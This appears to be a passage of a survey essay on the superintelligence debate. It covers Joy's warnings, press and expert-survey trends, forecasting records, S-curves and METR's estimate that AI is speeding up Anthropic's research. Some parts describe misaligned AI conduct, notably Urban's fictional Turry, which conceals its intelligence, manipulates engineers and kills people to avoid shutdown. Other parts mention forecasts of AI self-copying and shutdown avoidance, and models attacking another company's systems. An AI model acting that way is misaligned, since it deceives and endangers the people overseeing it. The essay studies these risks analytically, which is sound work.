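Sacks made a narrower accusation in October 2025, that Anthropic was spreading fear in pursuit of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He used the same phrase for Amodei's plan of November 2026. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises a similar suspicion, that the companies want rules that keep out new competitors.

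Amodei answered in 2025 that Anthropic had supported a Californian law that exempts smaller developers from most of its requirements. His 2026 proposal would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and would not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Altman has said he opposes regulatory capture and wants rules only for the most powerful systems. These are substantial answers, because a company that wanted to capture its regulator would normally ask for one mild national law and protection from lawsuits. They don't fully answer Karpf's version of the charge, which is that Amodei wants the government to impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so that the extra cost would fall mainly on its rivals.

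Anthropic's voluntary steps are better evidence of its motives than the essays are. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next, and that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are real setbacks for a company in a race. But 14 days is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require. A sincere leader who feared losing to less careful rivals might choose such a short wait, and so might one who wanted credit for caution without much delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to expect the limit to cost it much.

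## How popular writing, expert surveys and public opinion have moved

Popular writers discussed both the hopes and the fears about superintelligence long before company leaders did. In 2000 a technologist who had heard Kurzweil's predictions was alarmed by them, and by 2025 journalists were describing enthusiasts and alarmists as rival camps. Newspaper coverage was more hopeful than fearful for most of that time. AI researchers have also been hopeful, though many see a real chance of catastrophe. The public is more worried than the researchers are.

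### Bill Joy's alarm

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy (2000) dates his unease about advancing technology to the day he met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. They met in a hotel bar after a conference where both had spoken. Kurzweil said that technology would advance faster and faster, and that people would become robots or fuse with them. The philosopher John Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor.

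Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, though Joy learned this only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. He argued in the passage that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until society was too complicated to run without them and turning them off would amount to suicide. This would not require people to hand over power or machines to seize it. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Harari raised much the same fear during the company leaders' dispute of November 2026.

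Joy compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with nuclear weapons. He argued that engineered organisms and robots, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. Building a bomb took rare materials and large facilities, while the newer technologies might require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a disaster. Joy expected the computers of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, consistent with a doubling every eighteen months. He thought this might make an intelligent robot possible, and that robots able to build improved copies of themselves would soon follow. After a career spent trying to make software reliable, he suspected that engineers overestimate their ability to design things.

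Joy considered three responses. Colonising space would leave most people behind. A nanotechnological shield, which Drexler had proposed as an immune system for the planet, might malfunction and attack the living things it was supposed to protect. That left "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to a treaty in 1972.

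The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Joy admitted that inspectors would find the three technologies that worried him harder to police, since companies develop them for ordinary commercial uses. The Extropian leader Max More replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling relinquishment unrealistic and accusing Joy of ignoring people who had studied these questions for years.

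Unlike later safety researchers, Joy feared self-copying and misuse more than a machine with badly chosen goals. He wanted people to do without the technology, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom at the time wanted to build it safely. Later calls for a ban on superintelligence are closer to Joy's position than to theirs.

### Heaven, Hell and muddling through

In *Radical Evolution*, the *Washington Post* journalist Joel Garreau (2005) turned the disagreement into three scenarios. Kurzweil represents Heaven, in which people conquer disease and poverty more or less automatically as technology improves. Joy represents Hell, in which technology destroys much of humanity or the living world. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier represents Prevail, in which ordinary people muddle through and choose which technologies to accept. Lanier likes to point out that faster hardware doesn't make software more useful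 to the same degree. Garreau preferred Prevail and did not mind if this made him an optimist.

Bostrom reviewed Garreau's book in Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind*. He complained that Garreau had not separated the scenarios clearly, since the book also describes a "Singularity Scenario" that need not exclude the others. He also thought the chapter on Hell confused Joy's fear that people would die with the bioethicist Leon Kass's fear that the pursuit of technological mastery would undermine human dignity. A treaty on dangerous research might address Joy's fear but not Kass's.

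Garreau listed early warning signs for each scenario, and one sign of Heaven was that the phrase "The Singularity" would enter common usage. The phrase is now common, but Altman used it in July 2026 just after his company's models had attacked another company's systems, so its popularity is a poor guide to which future is coming. The book's more lasting idea is that people choose their future only in the Prevail scenario. Safety researchers agree that people can influence the outcome, but they are less sure that muddling through would work with a superintelligence, because that approach depends on people surviving their mistakes.

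### Tim Urban brings both sides to a mass audience

In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published the second part of *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a long essay on superintelligence illustrated with cartoons. It covered Kurzweil's hopes and Bostrom's fears at similar length. Knowledge at Wharton names Musk and Zuckerberg among the fans of his blog. The Future of Life Institute recommended the essay on its website, where Guan (2015, *Wait But Why*) called it "a perfect primer for the layperson".

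Urban took his central image from Bostrom, in which every species walks along a balance beam and nearly all have eventually fallen off one side into extinction. Superintelligence might be the first thing able to knock a species off the other side, into immortality. Urban put Kurzweil and Diamandis on "Confident Corner", because they were sure which way humanity would fall, and put Bostrom and Yudkowsky on "Anxious Avenue". Wait But Why reports that most of Kurzweil's critics thought the future he described was possible if people could reach superintelligence safely, though Urban had expected them to call it impossible.

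To explain the anxiety, Urban told a story about Turry, a small company's machine for writing notes that look handwritten. Turry becomes superintelligent, hides the fact, and persuades the engineers to connect her to the internet for an hour. A month later she kills everyone with poison gas, because people might switch her off, which would stop her from writing notes. The story makes instrumental convergence easy to grasp, but it is misleading about how engineers build AI. Urban writes that a machine's motivation is whatever its programmers made it, which is not true of today's trained models.

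Urban also wrote that "the median expert" expected superintelligence in 2060, a date that no expert had given. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median estimates were an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, then a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of that and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Urban guessed that the respondents would have given an even chance of superintelligence within twenty years, and he later added those years to 2040. His guess may be reasonable, but the addition probably makes the date too early. The respondents' early, middle and late dates for human-level AI were 2022, 2040 and 2075, so the late date was much further from the middle one than the early date was. When an uncertain wait has a long tail like this, the median for that wait and a second one combined is usually longer than the sum of their two medians.

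### Popular writing in 2025

By 2025 popular writers were increasingly taking sides or reporting on the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller, and Soares defended it in interviews. One question on the podcast Clearer Thinking was whether the book's "death sentence" for humanity was a realistic prediction or a worst-case thought experiment. The journalist Gregory Warner hosted the podcast series "The Last Invention", whose title echoes Good's 1965 paper. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he discussed the growing divide between "doomers" and "accelerationists".

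The science journalist Adam Becker rejected both camps in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argued that hopes of immortality and fears of a machine takeover belong to the same Silicon Valley ideology, and that neither has much basis in science. The chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares its title with Amodei's essay, describes Kurzweil's appearance at the South by Southwest festival in 2024. Kurzweil answered "Absolutely" when asked whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years, provided they lived another five years. He conceded that his own death before 2029 "would be a setback". Becker's scepticism about such promises is reasonable, as are Kelly's doubts about instant cures, but neither has much bearing on the safety researchers' argument.

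### The tone of the press

Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the 2009 Asilomar panel, later helped to study newspaper coverage of AI. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016 and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was and mark any of fifteen hopes and concerns it expressed.

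Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. Coverage fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz observe that this rise came after advances in neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level. Complaints that AI was making too little progress became less common.

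The figures for loss of control are based on only 231 paragraphs over thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a concern if just one of the three raters marked it. When they checked this rule for concerns about military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. The direction of the trend is probably right, but "more than triple" is a rough estimate.

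Newer studies cover more outlets but measure something different. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) used a language model to score 22,230 articles published by ten technology outlets between 2006 and July 2024. The tone was generally positive, but both positive and negative language have increased since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classed 18.3 percent as positive, 5.1 percent as negative and the rest as neutral.

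These scores cannot extend the *New York Times* series because they measure emotional tone, which, as Fast and Horvitz point out, differs from optimism about the future. A sad article about a dying child whom AI might have saved would score as negative, even though it is hopeful about AI. The scores also do not distinguish coverage of superintelligence from coverage of a new phone feature.

Studies that read the articles closely give a more cautious picture. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The articles dealt more with present uses of AI than with speculation, and were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. But they all date from the year before July 2022, so they predate ChatGPT. Another study, summarised in the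 University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found that American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers up to September 2023 often treated AI as inevitable but its consequences as open.

Media coverage of AI may differ in other countries. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, China's state-aligned media emphasise national pride and almost never discuss risks. The review also links differences in European coverage to differences in public opinion. Causation could run either way, since newspapers shape their readers' views but readers also choose newspapers they agree with.

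### Professional futurists who want controls

Kurzweil is the best-known futurist, but many professional futurists write scenarios for governments and companies and do not share his confidence. The Millennium Project, an international network of such futurists founded in 1996, has spent several years studying how governments should manage the arrival of AGI. It first questioned 55 AI experts and leaders from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere. It then ran a Delphi study, in which participants rate proposals, see how others rated them, and can revise their answers.

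In 2025 the network's head, Jerome Glenn, chaired a panel on AGI for a council of former presidents of the United Nations General Assembly. Bengio and Russell were members. The panel warned that people could lose control of AGI and recommended an international observatory to watch for it, a way to certify that AI systems are safe, a UN convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency. These are safety researchers' proposals as much as futurists'. The network's work on AGI doesn't show what most professional futurists think, since people who volunteer for a study of AGI governance probably already believe that AGI needs governing. But it does show that some professional futurists don't expect AGI to turn out well by itself.

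### What AI researchers have told surveys

Most respondents to the survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 were conference-goers already interested in AGI. A separate group of 29 of the most cited AI researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050, ten years later than the whole sample did. On average they gave an extremely bad outcome an 8 percent chance, compared with 18 percent for the whole sample. The conference-goers therefore seem to have made the overall forecast earlier and more pessimistic, as one would expect of people who had read Kurzweil and Bostrom.

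Barrat polled attendees at Goertzel's annual AGI conference, an even narrower sample because people who think AGI is impossible rarely attend such a conference. Wait But Why reports that 42 percent expected AGI by 2030 and only 2 percent said never.

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports replies from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Between those two surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

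The dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asked the other half how likely it was within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The first half's answers implied an even chance within 17 years, and the second half's within 34. The groups were random, so their opinions must have been much the same on average, and neither figure is a precise forecast. Both 2023 figures were still earlier than the combined figure for 2022.

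The researchers were divided on the intelligence explosion. The median answer was an even chance that an argument like Good's was broadly correct. In the version they were asked about, AI does nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. But the median researcher gave AI only a 10 percent chance of being vastly better than people at every profession two years after reaching the human level, and a 60 percent chance after thirty years.

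When asked about the long-run effects of human-level machines, 68 percent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median researcher also gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and nearly half of the optimists gave it at least that much. Many researchers both expect good results and fear disaster, so it is misleading to sort them into two separate groups.

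Their views on policy were just as mixed. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. But 39 percent said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, slightly more than the 35 percent who chose slower progress. More than half thought other people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

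These surveys took place three years before the events of 2026, and Grace and colleagues questioned a new sample each time. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, began regularly questioning a standing panel of several hundred experts. Unlike separate samples, such a panel can show whether individuals are changing their minds.

### Tools or agents

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for the ideas behind such differences. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Three disputes recurred: whether engineers design AI from the top down or let its abilities emerge from training, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

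The second and third disputes are connected. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted more caution.

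Field also tested how well the experts knew the safety researchers' ideas. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew the term less well were more likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Opinion may also affect familiarity, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

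Another part of the survey offers some evidence against Field's explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts, including an extract from Joy's essay, a passage by Russell, and a magazine article that did not mention AGI. If experts doubted the danger because nobody had explained it to them, the Joy and Russell texts should have changed their views more than the magazine article did. Field found no clear difference, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

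The sample is also limited because only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The two clusters are believable because they match what people on each side write, but the survey can't show how common each view is.

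### Forecasters and specialists

A 2022 forecasting tournament compared specialists' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 with those of "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting political and economic events. Grace and colleagues list the results for comparison with their own.

| Group | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
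| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Human-level AI has an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |

The AI experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', but the expert group was small and the uncertainty around its median runs from about 0.5 to 10 percent. The last row covers a broader event with no deadline, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

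The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why the two groups disagreed. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. They read each other's arguments, discussed them for weeks, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

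Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the most informative events they identified was an independent evaluator concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' own estimates implied that learning whether this would happen would narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. They agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40 percent.

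The sceptics had heard the arguments and accepted that AI could do harm, but they expected the world to change more slowly and wanted stronger evidence before accepting an unprecedented disaster as likely. Neither group's record settles who is right about extinction. Superforecasters are good at questions on which the past is a guide, but nobody has had practice at predicting human extinction. AI specialists know the technology, but they chose to work on it or to study its dangers, which may skew their views. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve after 2022. That weakens the sceptics' case for expecting slower change, but it doesn't show that a more capable AI would be hostile.

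### What the public thinks

The public has been uneasy about AI for longer than the tone of the press suggests. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) describes an earlier survey in Britain that presented people with eight common stories about AI, some hopeful and some fearful. Most of the stories made people more concerned than excited.

Americans have become more worried about AI. In 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. In June 2025 the figure was 50 percent, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared.

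Pew also compared the public with AI experts in 2024 and found that 56 percent of the experts, but only 17 percent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. This gap has little to do with superintelligence. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that most people worry about concrete problems such as losing their jobs, and that existential risk is not a prominent concern.

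People favour caution when a pollster raises the subject. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its wording probably raised the 64 percent figure, because few people would endorse building something not proven safe. Even so, the result is hard to read as public support for fast development.

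Most respondents have no special knowledge of superintelligence, so polls like this cannot show whether it would be dangerous. They are more useful for judging whether the public consents to it, a question Häggström raised. The institute's statement of October 2025 made such consent a condition for lifting its proposed ban. All of these polls predate the attack on Hugging Face and the company leaders' calls for a slowdown in 2026.

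## Whether superintelligence is near and how sudden it would be

Besides surveying what people expect, one can check how earlier forecasts turned out and how fast AI is improving. Kurzweil expects AI to match people in 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks no such event will happen this century. They disagree about the shape of the curve of technological progress. Safety researchers also care about this because it affects how much time people would have to notice and correct a mistake.

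### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve. It describes anything whose growth rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come, such as the number of rabbits in a fenced field:

X(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and k is the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to an ordinary exponential:

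X(t) ≈ L × e^(k(t − t₀))

When the quantity has reached a share p of its ceiling, this exponential is too high by p ÷ (1 − p).

| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential exceeds the S-curve |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

Real measurements are noisy, so nobody could tell the two curves apart in the first rows. Modis thinks most people would accept a 15 percent gap as clear, and by then the ceiling is only seven or eight times the current level.

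Early data also barely constrain the ceiling of an S-curve. When Modis fits one to world population since the time of Christ, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people. A fit to the last hundred years or so gives roughly ten billion.

Modis therefore needs some other reason to think the ceiling is near. He argues that nothing has a serious effect on society until it has reached about a tenth of its final size, just as a very small seedling may still be eaten by rabbits. By this rule, if technology is already changing society as much as Kurzweil says, it can grow by a factor of 14 at most. But Modis bases the rule largely on things that had already levelled off, such as American oil production, so it may not apply to something that hasn't. He applied it to computer chips and expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Apple's M3 Max, released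 in 2023, has 92 billion transistors, about thirty times as many as the Intel processor Modis plotted for 2012.

Kurzweil grants that each technology levels off but expects another to replace it. Modis answers that a series of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve, as Italian railways did when they spread in three waves. That is possible, but a forecaster would have to know how far along the larger curve we are, which is the original problem again. American oil production shows how hard this is. Its growth looked exponential until about 1951 and then slowed as Modis describes, but hydraulic fracturing later opened up new reserves, and annual output passed its 1970 peak in 2018.

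Modis made the same kind of mistake about the internet. In 2005 he forecast that internet use would level off at 72 percent in the United States and stay close to its existing 67 percent in the European Union, but both have since passed 90 percent. His forecast that the rest of the world would rise from 18 to 33 percent in ten years was not far off. He allowed that a new S-curve might begin after a decade or so of slow growth, but smartphones were on sale within two years, and there was no long lull.

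In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis looks back after twenty years and reports that an exponential would have brought three "cosmic" milestones, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but that none of them appeared. His logistic curve puts the next one at around 2033, possibly a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields. The missing milestones count against Kurzweil's smooth acceleration only if one accepts Modis's judgment of what qualifies, and someone else might have picked the success of neural networks in 2012.

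### How the forecasts have fared

In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The "essentially correct" predictions were ones he said would come true within a year or two. His figure of 86 percent correct combines the first two groups.

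In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers rate the same set of predictions, divided into 172 statements, on a five-point scale from true to false. Their verdicts split roughly evenly between right and wrong. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and more than half of their verdicts were outright "false". For example, Kurzweil had expected keyboards to be rare by 2019.

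Getting about half of his ten-year forecasts right is respectable, since many of them would have seemed odd in 1999, but it is far below the 86 percent Kurzweil gave himself. A forecaster who grades his own predictions remembers what he meant and can give himself the benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil has been better at predicting what would happen than when, which matters a good deal for a forecast that consists mainly of two dates.

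Other futurists have mixed records. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of predictions by three science-fiction writers. Isaac Asimov did fairly well and Robert Heinlein did badly. The programmer Dan Luu scored a wider group of well-known futurists that year and was much harsher, giving Kurzweil about 7 percent. He found that people who forecast narrower subjects they knew well did far better. Kurzweil's scores, which include both 7 and 86 percent, depend heavily on which predictions the marker picks and how strictly he reads them.

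Horner argues in *Googling the Future* that the only rational response to futurists is profound scepticism, and that better evidence and technique would not fix the problem. But people who plan for the future can't avoid forecasting. Someone who ignores every prediction of change is in effect assuming that little will change, and that assumption has held up poorly for AI recently.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with about eighteen months of results. Benjamin Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen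 months.

In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. The score had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. One reason he gives for the miss is that test scores often follow a logistic curve, or S-curve, on which steady progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer, p ÷ (1 − p), by the same factor each year. A rise from 2 to 4 percent roughly doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Someone who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 percent and expects the same two-point gain from 10 percent will therefore guess much too low.

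Revenue forecasts also proved too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

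A smaller tally seems to show the opposite. In August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts, and only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses include Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five forecasts are a very small sample, and the site collects the "loudest" ones, so it is likely to find exaggerations. The two reviews can both be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the ledger but nearly right for Todd.

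Todd's choice of questions also affects the results, because many of them concern benchmarks, the tasks AI companies find easiest to measure and improve on. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and Todd agrees they were right. People underestimated how fast AI would learn to do things more than how fast it would change the economy.

The best-known detailed forecast falls between these results. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They calculated that the jump to superintelligence would therefore come between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they revised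 the pace to about 75 percent, for which the same calculation gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. They warned that growth in computing power and staff would probably slow, which would push the dates back unless AI made up the difference by doing the research itself.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI's most striking results are in mathematics. Todd writes that in September AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, though formal validation could take several years. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices can be done in about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2. The Riemann hypothesis, which Yudkowsky and Soares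 chose as a feat for their fictional AI Sable, was also proved with AI that month.

The record for software engineering is longer. METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete by how long a human programmer would need for them. The newsletter Understanding AI lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, which means task length doubled every five months or slightly less, on average.

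Because AI keeps reaching the top score on individual tests, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's expected score on any test is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch estimates all of these together from many models and tests, so a new and harder test can take over when an old one levels off. The result resembles Kurzweil's chain of S-curves. On this scale GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gain of 24 points in fifteen months is faster than the trend.

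None of these systems is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because they do not greatly exceed people at nearly everything. The tests mostly consist of well-defined tasks with checkable answers, and a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests. Todd reports that AI assisted with only 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. Still, it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the early dates, such as Kurzweil's 2029, now three years away, merely because they sound extravagant.

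### Gradual change or a sudden lead

People who expect superintelligence soon can still disagree about how abruptly it would come. Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. In 2018, Christiano proposed calling the change gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this gradual change would make the world economy grow faster than it ever has. Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while today's rate of about 3 percent doubles it in roughly 23 years.

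Yudkowsky long expected a single project to pull far ahead. Robin Hanson, who debated this with him at length in 2008, expected many firms to improve together by buying and copying one another's work. Whether developers stay close together depends partly on how fast AI improves. If a second developer is always six months behind the leader and both gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the second trails by 7 points. If both improve twice as fast, it trails by 14. If the pace keeps rising, a short delay could be the difference between a system that people can oversee and one that they can't.

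How suddenly AI improves matters because people usually make technology safe by trial and error. Modis gives the example of American road deaths, which rose steeply until the mid-1920s and then stayed near 24 a year per 100,000 people for about sixty years, although the number of cars kept growing. He takes this as evidence that society controls runaway trends without anyone planning it. But drivers, lawmakers and engineers could respond because there were many separate accidents and the survivors could change the rules. If AI improves gradually and many developers have systems of similar strength, people may be able to learn from its failures in the same way. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for instance, helped persuade Amodei that companies should slow down.

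If one system pulled ahead suddenly, methods of control would have to work the first time, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and no rival could hold it back. Gradual change would give people more than one attempt, but it is not safe in itself. It took decades to get lead out of petrol after the first warnings, and companies could come to depend on AI systems that all share one fault.

The leading public models are close in capability for now, which favours Hanson's view, but they may be a poor guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies keep stronger models for internal use and can run them with far more computing power than any customer. If a sudden lead is coming, it will probably start with these internal models.

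### METR's estimate

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

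The public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that the cause is not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

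Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

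The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has modelled this question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, uses a three-step calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to argue that the study's figure is more alarming than it sounds.

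1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half the growth and compute continues at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
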